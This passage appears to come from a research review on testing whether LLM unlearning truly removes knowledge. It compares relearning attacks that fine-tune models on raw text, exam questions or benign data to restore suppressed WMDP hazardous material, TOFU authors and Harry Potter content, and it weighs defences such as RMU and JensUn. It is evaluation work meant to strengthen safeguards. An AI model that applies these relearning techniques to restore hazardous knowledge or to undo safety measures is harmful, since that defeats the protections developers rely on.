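A third of each dataset is about 245 questions, so a single accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and a 5-point difference in one run would be weak evidence. But raw text did better in all six RMU runs on WMDP and in all six on MMLU, where the smallest difference was 11 points, so the difference is probably real for these models.

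The choice of format can also change an evaluator's conclusion. Qian and colleagues divided WMDP into four folds and applied layered RMU. When an attacker fine-tuned the model on questions with answers from the last two folds, accuracy on the first fold rose to only 27%, close to chance. With raw text from the same two folds, it reached 47%. An evaluator who had tried only questions could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge in the first fold had been removed.

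Qian and colleagues say that the advantage of raw text becomes visible only because layering makes models resist fine-tuning on questions with answers. Their MMLU results suggest otherwise, since the gap between the two formats is slightly wider for ordinary RMU than for the layered version.

SimNPO is the clearest exception among the methods. Raw text did better than questions in some of its runs and worse in others, by up to 4 points each way, and the average difference was close to zero. The Years dataset, which asks when twentieth-century events happened, is also an exception. Raw text had almost no advantage there for RMU, and questions did better by 6 points for RMU-Split, although RMU-Split had shown the widest gap of any method on WMDP. The amount of recovery data mattered too. When the attacker relearned two folds of Years instead of one, questions overtook raw text for ordinary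 RMU, which recovered to an average of 61.3% with questions but stayed at 58.0% with raw text. An evaluator therefore can't predict the stronger format from the unlearning method alone.

### When questions recovered more

In Deeb and Roger's comparison of losses, by contrast, training on the whole multiple-choice item worked better than training on plain text, which they had formatted differently from the text used for unlearning. It also worked better than training on the letter and the answer without the question. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large the advantage over plain text was.

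The two results may be compatible. When the model has to predict the question as well as the answer, it trains on a passage about the subject that ends in an answer. Such data could have some of the effect of raw text and also give practice in answering. A model that has to predict only the answer's letter learns from one token per question. Qian and colleagues don't specify which tokens they computed the loss on in their question runs. If they used only the letter, they compared raw text with a weak form of the question attack, and repeating the experiment with the loss on the whole item might reduce or reverse the gap.

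They also used a single learning rate for both formats, whereas Deeb and Roger tried six, the highest 32 times the lowest. A rate that suits one format may be too low for the other. Neither experiment shows which format is stronger when the evaluator has tuned both well.

### The format used for unlearning

The better choice may depend partly on the format the developer used for unlearning. Feng and colleagues found that relearning is faster when the two formats match. They tested two models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material, one through NPO with multiple-choice questions and the other through RMU with full documents. They fine-tuned each model separately on questions and on documents from the retain set, producing four relearned models. They conclude that a successful test may require knowing how the developer carried out the unlearning.

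The experiment can't show that matching the formats caused the faster recovery, because the unlearning method changed along with the format. The four models would show the same pattern if models unlearned with NPO always recovered faster from questions, and those unlearned with RMU from documents, whatever data format the developer used. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to apply each method with each format and then relearn each of the four resulting models in both formats, which would take eight runs instead of four.

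Deeb and Roger varied the format of the unlearning data on WMDP but always used multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing. Plain text gave the best balance of results across methods. But gradient difference worked best when the unlearning data were also multiple-choice questions and the loss was computed only on the answer. Matching formats made the safeguard look stronger here, whereas Feng and colleagues found that it made relearning quicker. Deeb and Roger measured accuracy after a full attack and also matched the format of the final test, while Feng and colleagues measured the number of samples needed. Deeb and Roger's result suggests that a safeguard may look stronger than it is if its developer builds and tests it with the same sort of question.

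They also found that RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was related to the tested facts but did not necessarily contain them. They take this as a sign that RMU's effects spread more widely.

Two papers show how narrow the effects of unlearning can be even without a relearning attack. The method in *DUET* (2026) normally trains on questions about Harry Potter, but rewriting the questions as statements improved forgetting on a test that asked the model to continue a passage. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, after unlearning, models made more errors on true-or-false questions, and on questions about whether a given reason explains a claim, than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. The error rate fell sharply when the questions paraphrased the forgotten claims. Question data therefore covers several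 formats, and a model may have lost access to a fact through one type of question but not another.

Matching could help explain why raw text did better against RMU on WMDP, since Qian and colleagues used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had unlearned on prose and released. Matching alone would not explain why the advantage of raw text was 13 points on MMLU and under 3 on Years.

### How raw text could repair a model

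Qian and colleagues suggest that raw text realigns a model's internal representations (the patterns of activation that stand for the things a text is about) more directly than questions do. RMU disturbs those patterns, so training that restores them should reverse RMU's effect. SimNPO acts on output probabilities, which might leave less for raw text to repair.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, describe how such a repair could happen. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" in many ways. It could remove the fact, but it could also weaken the model's representation of "capital", or of the rule that an answer follows "is". They compared how unlearning each fact would change the weights, and estimated that unlearning this sentence weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid"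 84% as strongly. Unlearning therefore damages representations that many facts share. An attacker's text uses the same representations, so training on it repairs them and restores even facts that never appear in the text.

They tested this idea on 50 unlearning runs with WMDP questions, following each with the same fine-tuning attack. They recorded the accuracy when the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting that occurred before that point survived the attack, but the attack usually reversed forgetting that occurred later. This fits the idea that relearning repairs collateral damage, though the test didn't compare data formats.

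*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks at the damage directly. Its authors took a model's activations on the forget set and found the directions along which they varied most. Unlearning changed the model mainly along those dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. With some simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$:

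$$\text{Share reversed}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T = 3$, relearning reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a thirtieth of that variance, the same attack reverses less than 10%. When the authors kept an unlearning method away from the 32 most dominant directions, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after relearning fell from 37.2% to 31.6%. Keeping it away from 32 random directions made no such difference.

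The formula assumes that the recovery data vary along the same main directions as the forget set. Format may affect how well this assumption holds, because prose on the subject may share more of those directions than multiple-choice questions with the loss computed on the answer letters A to D. The paper does not test this, but an evaluator could measure the overlap for each format before fine-tuning and check whether it predicts recovery.

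The explanation doesn't fit some of the results. If raw text were better at repairing the damage that RMU does, it should also have won clearly on Years, but it lost to questions there for RMU-Split. The explanation for SimNPO is incomplete too. Sondej and Yang found that one loss acting on the output stopped a model from recalling harmful answers but not from recognizing them among four choices, while losses acting on representations prevented both. This supports the idea that output-based methods leave the internal knowledge more or less intact. But in Qian and colleagues' experiments, SimNPO lowered multiple-choice scores to an average of 29%, so it must have interfered with recognition somehow.

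### How questions could restore access

Questions may also help by teaching the model to answer. A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked in a particular way. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separates storing a fact from retrieving it with a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, one small model learned the capitals of fictional countries only from statements such as "The capital of A is B". A second model saw the same facts as statements and in four other forms, including questions. In the second stage, both models learned the capitals of new countries from statements alone.

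Both models completed the sentence "The capital of X is" almost perfectly for the new countries. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the model trained only on statements gave the right capital in 0.0% of cases and the other model in 97.7%. Neither had seen that exact form in training. The first model had learned the facts but could not retrieve them through the new form, and four times as much training on the statements left its score at zero.

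Even wrong answers taught the models to retrieve facts. Jang and colleagues repeated the first stage with every country paired with another country's capital, and the model later gave the right capital for 64% of the new countries in the list form. Training on currencies instead of capitals raised this to 90%. The researchers traced much of the effect to the activations just before the answer. Replacing those activations with ones from a successful prompt raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 96%, and the reverse replacement reduced accuracy on the original form from nearly 100% to 2%.

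In a relearning test, raw text might make suppressed facts available in prose while the model still fails a multiple-choice exam, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate recovery. Questions might restore the model's ability to answer without supplying any suppressed facts. To check for this, an evaluator could fine-tune another copy of the model on questions with deliberately wrong answers, or on questions from an unrelated subject. If that copy recovers as much as one trained on correct answers, the content of the questions contributed little. Evaluators could also try an attack that mixes raw text on the suppressed subject with ordinary exam questions on other subjects, since this could repair the representations and restore access at the same time.

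These results come mainly from a model with 410 million weights and facts it learned from a single type of sentence. Larger models learn most facts from many differently worded texts and see many exam questions. The somewhat larger Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved 60% of the facts through the list form without extra help. Jang and colleagues warn that model size, pretraining and instruction tuning may change the effect. In an unlearned model, though, the safeguard may have blocked exactly the usual route from question to answer.

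*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) gives a theoretical account of the same process. In its simplified model, fine-tuning makes the question format trigger recall of facts stored during pretraining, including facts absent from the fine-tuning data. But the fine-tuning data must cover enough of the relations, such as "was born in" or "is the capital of", and enough of the phrasings through which the model first learned the facts. Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama models showed the predicted trends.

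This may explain the odd results on Years. All its questions involve the same relation, between an event and its year, so a few questions are enough to cover it. MMLU's questions span many subjects and relations, so a sample would leave more of them uncovered. Training on questions should then work relatively well on Years and badly on MMLU, which is what Qian and colleagues found. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an evaluator could test it by varying the number of relations in the recovery questions while keeping the number of questions fixed.

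### Teaching new facts and recovering old ones

Questions with answers seem to work better than articles for teaching a model new facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran nearly 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, varying the facts, the number of facts, the data format and the test. Question-answer pairs were among the most effective formats, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the least. In one experiment, a model trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about events from after its pretraining answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

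*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also finds a drawback to learning from repeated statements. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another, models trained this way often gave answers that were roughly correct but failed strict marking. They scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Models that had learned from reworded statements and question-answer pairs did better on such questions under strict marking.

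This order is roughly the opposite of the one Qian and colleagues found for recovery on WMDP and MMLU. If their attacks had worked mainly by teaching the answers, questions would probably have had the advantage, so the difference is mild evidence that their raw text recovered knowledge rather than taught it. The evidence is only mild because short statements may teach better than long articles, and because the tested facts came from folds outside the recovery data, so any teaching would have been indirect.

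Evaluators shouldn't rank recovery formats by how well they add new knowledge to a model. An article that would be a poor way to train a new fact into a model may still be a good way to recover that fact if the model had already learned it and it was suppressed.

### What a fair comparison would need

Qian and colleagues trained on questions for eight epochs (passes through the data) and on raw text for five, because accuracy on the training questions took longer to level off. They kept the best score from any epoch, so training on questions had three more chances to produce a high score. The extra epochs therefore can't explain why raw text did better.

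The number of updates could explain the difference in results. If the text consisted of three statements for each question, as in Deeb and Roger's data, a fold of 245 questions would come with 735 statements. With batches of four, five epochs of text would take about 920 updates, compared with 490 for eight epochs of questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out the same problem with comparisons that fix the number of epochs. The number of tokens used to compute the loss probably differed too, and by more if the question runs trained only on the answer letter.

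A more serious gap is that Qian and colleagues report no results for the original Zephyr after the same fine-tuning on raw text. Suppose the original scores 60% on WMDP after training on questions and 65% after training on text. Raw text's 5-point lead over questions against ordinary RMU would then reflect a general effect of training on text, not a property of the safeguard. This is a real possibility because ordinary RMU recovered to 64% on the tested MMLU subjects with raw text, although the original model scored only 58% on MMLU as a whole. The tested subjects may be easier, or the text may have done more than undo the unlearning. Researchers would also need to fine-tune a model that never knew the facts, to rule out the possibility that the training taught them.

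An evaluator could settle most of this by writing the same facts in both formats and fine-tuning a separate copy of the original model on each, with the loss computed on every token. To learn which format recovers more for a given amount of training, the evaluator should match the number of updates or tokens. To judge whether a safeguard holds, it makes more sense to tune the training for each format separately and keep the best result from each, because an attacker has no reason to give both formats the same amount of training.

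Recent tests of new defences have mostly used one format. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* fine-tunes every model on 50 documents from the forget set, at one learning rate and for at most 500 steps. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more, and claims only to compare methods at that budget. *RepSelect* (2026) fine-tunes models on prose paraphrases of half the WMDP questions and tests them on the other half in multiple-choice form. This keeps the tested facts out of the recovery data, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning on the questions themselves would have recovered.

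*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests more kinds of data on TOFU, along with different learning rates, optimizers and training lengths. A mixture of forget-set and retain-set examples recovered the most, and indirect substitutes recovered far less. However, the mixtures differ mainly in content rather than format. The most effective one also contains the forgotten examples, so some of the apparent recovery may be new learning.

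Adding questions to a test like the one in *RepSelect* would take little work, because its biology attack uses 282 short paraphrases and the multiple-choice questions they are based on already exist.

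## Testing with benign data that contains none of the suppressed material

Benign data contain none of the suppressed facts, so they are much less likely to teach a model the answers than articles or questions on the subject are. If an unlearned model can again give the founding date of the World Health Organization after fine-tuning on text about bread, the date must have remained in its weights. Researchers call this kind of recovery *benign relearning*.

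A failure to recover the date is much less informative. The model may still hold it, and text about bread may just be a poor way to reach it. When knowledge does return, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that it was hidden rather than removed:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{return})}{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{return})}=\frac{P(\text{return}\mid\text{hidden})}{P(\text{return}\mid\text{removed})}\times\frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{removed})}.$$

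Suppose fine-tuning on benign data restores hidden knowledge half the time, and appears to restore removed knowledge 2% of the time because of lucky guesses or a leaked answer. Recovery then makes the odds that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed 25 times higher, while failure only halves them. If the data are so unrelated to the suppressed material that they rarely restore even hidden knowledge, failure leaves the odds almost unchanged.

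Researchers differ on what counts as benign. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* requires only that the recovery data not overlap with the examples the evaluator hopes to recover, so reworded copies of those examples would be allowed. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, require that the data not answer any test question directly. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, look for data that have little or no mutual information with the suppressed knowledge. To conclude from recovery that the knowledge was still in the model, researchers need data that meet this last, strictest condition, or a control that rules out the model having learned the knowledge from the recovery data.

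### Public articles and general facts

Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model because its weights are public or a company offers fine-tuning as a service. The attacker doesn't have the original model or the whole forget set, but may have part of that set or public material on a related subject.

They first tried part of the forget set, which is benign only in a loose sense. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs that mentioned only one book by each author and asked it for the other books. The attack recovered missing titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. A control copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU produced none of the missing titles after training on the same pairs. A similar control did improve on Feng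 and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but guessing one of four options is much easier than guessing the title of an invented book.

Hu and colleagues made a Llama 2 chat model memorize eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, then unlearn them. They then fine-tuned it on general facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4, that included none of the paragraphs. The model regained much of its ability to continue passages from the novel word for word, especially after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO. The facts alone could not have taught it the wording, because training the original Llama 2 on them left the overlap between its output and the true text almost unchanged (0.145 before and 0.141 after, on a scale from 0 to 1).

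For WMDP, they took 15 test questions, found public articles related to each, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. They then used GPT-4 to score the models' free-text answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1.0 and 1.7, and fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised it again to between 5.1 and 5.2.

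The WMDP result matters most for safety, but it has the weakest control. GPT-4 wrote the paragraphs with specific test questions in view, and Hu and colleagues relied on another pass by a language model to remove any answers. They did not use the same paragraphs to train a model that lacked the hazardous knowledge. An evaluator could now run that control with one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

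### How closely the data must be related

Hu and colleagues also tested different recovery texts on a model that had unlearned WMDP through gradient ascent. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 24.7% before relearning to 47.8% with relevant general knowledge in English and 43.8% with similar material in German, but only to 25.1% with gibberish. An evaluator who tried only gibberish would have missed the knowledge that the other texts apparently brought back.

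In a smaller experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 to memorize lists of common names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model produced it in every test. With three appearances it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Fine-tuning on women's names instead recovered the pair in 20% of tests, and fine-tuning on gibberish did so in 9%. Recovery seems to depend on how strongly the original training linked the fine-tuning data to the unlearned content. Researchers still dispute whether a shared topic or a shared sentence form matters more.

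Fazel and colleagues can follow the process more directly in knowledge-graph embeddings. To forget a fact, an unlearning method changes the lists of numbers that represent the two things the fact connects. This also makes the model worse at other true facts about them. Ordinary training on those other facts moves the numbers back, which also restores the forgotten fact. Sondej and Yang describe a similar repair of shared representations in language models.

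*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning (2026)* gives a theoretical argument that training a language model on related text can revive forgotten knowledge if the training favours answers that contain the knowledge over answers that don't. The theory covers unlearning methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, but only for knowledge that the model acquired through fine-tuning, so it applies more naturally to TOFU than to WMDP.

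### Ten passages of general biology

Łucki and colleagues took models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and fine-tuned them on data with three levels of relatedness to that material: hazardous abstracts from the forget set, general biology from the retain set, or Wikipedia text. They used between 5 and 1,000 samples.

Łucki and colleagues found that an RMU model reached 61.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on ten benign samples from the retain set, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Feng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that five retain-set samples raised accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, but Łucki and colleagues attribute the 62.4% figure to five samples from the forget set.

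The ten-sample result is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Each passage had at most 1,024 tokens, and training for three epochs, one passage at a time, took only 30 updates. The score rose by almost 32 points, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten passages of general biology could hardly have taught the model that many answers. Some of the gain may have come from a restored ability to use clues in the questions, but 61.6% is well above what a model would score by always picking the longest choice.

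The same ten-sample test raised an NPO model's score from 29.5% to only 52.7%. Łucki and colleagues suggest that NPO may remove knowledge more deeply than RMU, since it also withstood most of their other attacks better. But they fine-tuned the RMU model on running text and the NPO model on multiple-choice questions, so the format may explain part of the difference. NPO had also lowered general ability on MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%. With 1,000 retain-set samples, the models recovered fully whatever the method, including one trained to refuse, so stopping at ten samples could easily have made NPO look more effective than it was.

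### A cleaner control in image classifiers

It is hard to tell exactly which training examples gave a language model a piece of knowledge. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* by using small image classifiers, which they could retrain from scratch. They tried to make a classifier forget 500 photographs of airplanes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

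The 500 photographs to be unlearned showed atypical airplanes, because a good classifier recognizes a typical one whether or not it has seen that photograph before. After unlearning, accuracy on these photographs was around 50%. Fine-tuning the classifiers on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without the 500 photographs stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. The retain set alone therefore could not have produced the recovery, and the unlearned classifiers must have kept some trace of the 500 photographs.

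The retain set worked better than new photographs from the same collection, especially when the attacker had few or none of the forgotten photographs. If the same is true of language models, evaluators should use the developer's retain set where they can, since a substitute on the same subject may recover less. However, the experiment concerns memory of individual photographs, which may behave differently from knowledge spread across many documents.

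Siddiqui and colleagues also found that unlearning methods resisted relearning better if they moved the weights further from their original values. One simple method added random noise to every weight and then repaired the classifier by training it on the retain set. It resisted relearning much better than most existing methods, but the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

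### Defences that withstand benign data

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, propose a language-model defence called JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" while keeping its outputs on the retain set unchanged. It measures the difference between two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

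$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a more common measure of the same kind. The choice matters most at the start of unlearning, when the model gives the words "No idea" only a small probability $q$. The gradient with respect to the model's outputs has size $2(1-q)$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JensUn. If $q$ is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. JensUn therefore makes smaller changes at first, and a developer can continue unlearning for longer without ruining the model.

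A stock reply such as "No idea" looks more like learned refusal than lost knowledge, so the relearning tests are the main evidence of whether the knowledge was removed. Singh and colleagues wrote 100 forget-set questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Before unlearning, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 could answer 76% of the questions in at least one of several versions. After unlearning, they fine-tuned it for 600 steps on one of two recovery sets. The first had 200 questions with answers about unrelated facts, from geography to sports. The second was the retain set, with 400 questions on neighbouring subjects such as Apollo 11 and Pompeii.

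The table gives accuracy on the forgotten questions. KL-Div is a method that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead.

| Method | Unlearning steps | Before relearning | After real-world facts | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 200 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| KL-Div | 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
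| RMU | 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

A single benign test can miss knowledge that another recovers. With the version of JensUn that used 200 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on real-world facts recovered only three correct answers out of 100, so an evaluator who ran only that test might conclude that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning on the retain set recovered 23. After 400 unlearning steps, neither set recovered more than three. Damage to the model doesn't explain this result, because the 400-step version scored 0.53 in an automated comparison where 0.5 means responses as good as the original model's. RMU scored 0.36 and gradient difference scored 0.15.

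JensUn also did fairly well when the recovery data came from the forget set. After fine-tuning on two of the five subjects, the model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a separate test, the model unlearned the Salem questions and then relearned half of them, which brought back one of the ten held-out questions.

These are good results, but every recovery set consisted of questions with answers, as did the unlearning data and the final test. Qian and colleagues found that fine-tuning on raw text recovered more than fine-tuning on questions did in several models unlearned with RMU, but Singh and colleagues did not try raw text against JensUn. Singh and colleagues also reported only one learning rate, although they searched for a suitable number of steps.

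It is not yet clear why JensUn resists relearning. Singh and colleagues argue that it changes the original model less than other methods do, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues found more resistance in classifiers whose weights had moved further. Both may be right, since a model's weights can change a lot while its behaviour on most questions stays the same. Measuring how far JensUn moves the weights would help settle this.

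For knowledge graphs, Fazel and colleagues predict how later training will repair the model and choose changes that should survive that training. Their method reduced leakage by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest existing method for knowledge graphs, depending on the graph and the type of embedding.

### Choosing the distance, samples and steps

If a safeguard has passed only a benign test, the evaluator can conclude that fine-tuning on similar data for a similar time is unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident. This is useful to a developer whose customers fine-tune the model for their own work. But it is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed or that the safeguard would withstand a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose data much closer to the forgotten subject. In the earlier notation, a benign test usually measures one of the smaller values of $R(f)$.

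Evaluators can start with data far from the suppressed subject, such as encyclopedia text that they have searched to confirm it contains none of the suppressed facts. If the knowledge returns and a reference model trained on the same data gains nothing, they have shown that the safeguard only hid the knowledge. If nothing returns, they should use data closer to the subject, first the developer's retain set and then general facts about the subject itself. Closer data recover more knowledge but are also more likely to teach or imply the answers, so comparison with the reference model becomes more important at each step.

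Ten passages made a convincing case against RMU because a small sample limits how much the data could have taught the model. A large sample is better for testing a claim that the safeguard holds. However, Łucki and colleagues also increased the number of updates with the sample size, from 30 updates for ten samples to 3,000 for 1,000 samples. An evaluator could test whether variety or training time matters by repeating the ten samples for 3,000 updates.

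More training does not always recover more suppressed material. In one of Hu and colleagues' TOFU tests, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 30 steps but only 20% after 60. For one author, the model gave the right title after 30 steps, but after 48 it invented one resembling the book in its recovery data. An evaluator who tested only the final model would have missed this recovery. Saving the model at regular intervals and reporting the highest score is safer. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates recovery a little, so the reference model's score should come from the same number of attempts.

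## Choosing the wording: shared sentence patterns, shared topics and paraphrases

Benign data that resemble the suppressed material usually restore more of it. Researchers disagree about whether a shared topic or a shared sentence pattern matters more, and an evaluator who assumes the wrong one will run a weak test.

### Three levels of relevance

For the relearning part of BLUR, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) prepared recovery data at three levels of topical relevance for each of three benchmarks: WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people. For Harry Potter, the most relevant data were paragraphs about the character, the middle level was general text about wizards and magic, and the lowest was *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless Latin filler text. For WMDP, the middle level was college biology, and for RWKU it was popular car brands. They left out TOFU because relevance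 to its invented people is hard to grade.

Their score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the tested model's answer. The table averages this score over three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set.

| Benchmark | Before relearning | High relevance | Middle relevance | Filler text |
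|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| RWKU | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that relearning with more relevant data recovers more. They also write that relearning improved the score on every dataset, even with barely relevant text. On RWKU, however, filler text lowered the score for all three methods. Text about car brands did almost as well there as text about films and celebrities, which is odd if recovery depends on topic.

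In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon and colleagues object that the three sets differed in size, so one epoch of training gave the larger sets more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, and on WMDP the second most relevant set overtook the most relevant one after two steps. They repeated the experiment with gradient ascent and NPO, trained on each set for the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared, and on Harry Potter the filler did about as well as the other two sets.

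The objection is sound, but the new experiment also has limits. The models were trained for only 9 steps on WMDP, 30 on Harry Potter and 4 on RWKU, so the experiment shows which data work fastest, and differences between the datasets might reappear with longer training. The score also measures factual knowledge poorly. If the original model answers "Harry Potter's birthday is July 31" and the relearned one answers "Harry Potter's birthday is March 4", four of the six words match and the score is 0.67. Filler text could therefore raise the score by restoring fluent sentences without restoring any knowledge.

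### Measuring similar wording

Yoon and colleagues propose that shared sentence patterns drive recovery. They measure them with the edit distance $d(s_1,s_2)$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

The question "Who wrote Emma?" has 15 characters. Changing it to "Who wrote Dune?" takes four substitutions, so the similarity is $1-4/15=0.73$. Changing it to "Is Emma long?" takes 12 edits, so the similarity is only 0.20, although both questions are about the same novel. The similarity between two datasets is the average score over all pairs of sentences.

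The measure depends partly on length. The edit distance between two texts is at least the difference between their lengths, so the similarity can't exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. For example, a 60-character question and a 240-character sentence can't score above 0.25, however similar their grammar.

The similarity measure is hard to use on BLUR. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of the apparent advantage of relevant data to similar wording, but all nine sets have similarity scores between 0.177 and 0.225. On WMDP and RWKU, less relevant sets also score lower, so these benchmarks can't separate the effect of wording from that of relevance. On Harry Potter, the filler scores 0.005 higher than the text about wizards.

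### The same authors or the same question

Their TOFU experiment separates topic from wording much better. They took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned all 200 invented authors and made it forget ten. The target questions asked for these authors' full names, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

- The topic set asked other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where one was born or which prizes another had won. Its similarity to the target questions was 0.23.
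- The pattern set asked for the full names of authors whom the model was supposed to remember. Its similarity was 0.45.

An answer counted only if it contained the author's exact full name. The pattern set recovered more names than the topic set after unlearning with each of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the topic set recovered no names, however long relearning lasted, while the pattern set recovered some within a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but the pattern set could restore them completely. In one set of results, the pattern set recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47, while the topic set recovered none.

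A model retrained without the forgotten authors gave none of their names after training on either set, so neither set had taught the names. The result also held for Phi-1.5, and for Llama 2 when all the weights were trained instead of only a small number of added ones (a technique called LoRA). LoRA recovered names faster, possibly because its learning rate was 50 times higher.

An evaluator who tried only questions about the forgotten authors would have passed a model that retained most of their names. That is a large error for a single-format test, and both sets contain open questions with short answers.

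### Wording or the kind of answer

The two sets differ in more than wording. Every question in the pattern set asks for a person's name, as the target questions do, while those in the topic set ask for birthplaces, prizes and genres. Fine-tuning on the pattern set might therefore restore a general ability to give names, and the phrase "What is the full name of" might contribute little.

The topic set also differs from the pattern set in the direction of recall. A typical topic question names the author and asks for a detail, while the target question and the questions in the pattern set give details and ask for the name. Language models often learn a fact in one direction without being able to state it in the other. That would explain why the topic set failed even though it contained the forgotten names, and why the model that had never seen those names learned nothing from it.

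Yoon and colleagues checked that their result did not depend on edit distance. They picked the 190 most similar questions by edit distance, by sequences of parts of speech and by grammatical trees, and each selection recovered 60% to 80% of the names. But the model also had 190 remembered authors, so the three measures may have picked largely the same name questions. The check shows that the measures agree about these questions, but it does not separate the effect of wording from the effect of the kind of answer.

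Two more recovery sets would help separate the effect of wording from that of the kind of answer. One would ask for the remembered authors' names in quite different words. The other would keep the phrase "What is the full name of" but ask about publishers or prizes. If wording drives recovery, the second set should work better. If the kind of answer does, the first should.

### Knowledge from pretraining

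TOFU's facts follow a few rigid patterns, so the effect might be an artefact of the dataset. Yoon and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on knowledge from pretraining.

In one study, researchers used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. The forget set contained fan chat and trivia questions, and they tested the model on ten of those questions. Fine-tuning it on paragraphs about Harry had little effect, although the paragraphs contained full or partial answers to five of the ten. Fine-tuning it on trivia about other stories, such as a question about Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored its scores and sometimes raised them above the original model's.

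Scores higher than the original model's suggest that fine-tuning on trivia did more than undo the unlearning. This version of Llama 2 was not trained as a chat assistant, and GPT-4o graded how well each response answered the question, so practice at answering trivia could have raised the grades by itself. Testing this would require giving the original model the same fine-tuning. Some of the questions, such as the one about the ultimate message of the series, are also easy to answer plausibly without much knowledge.

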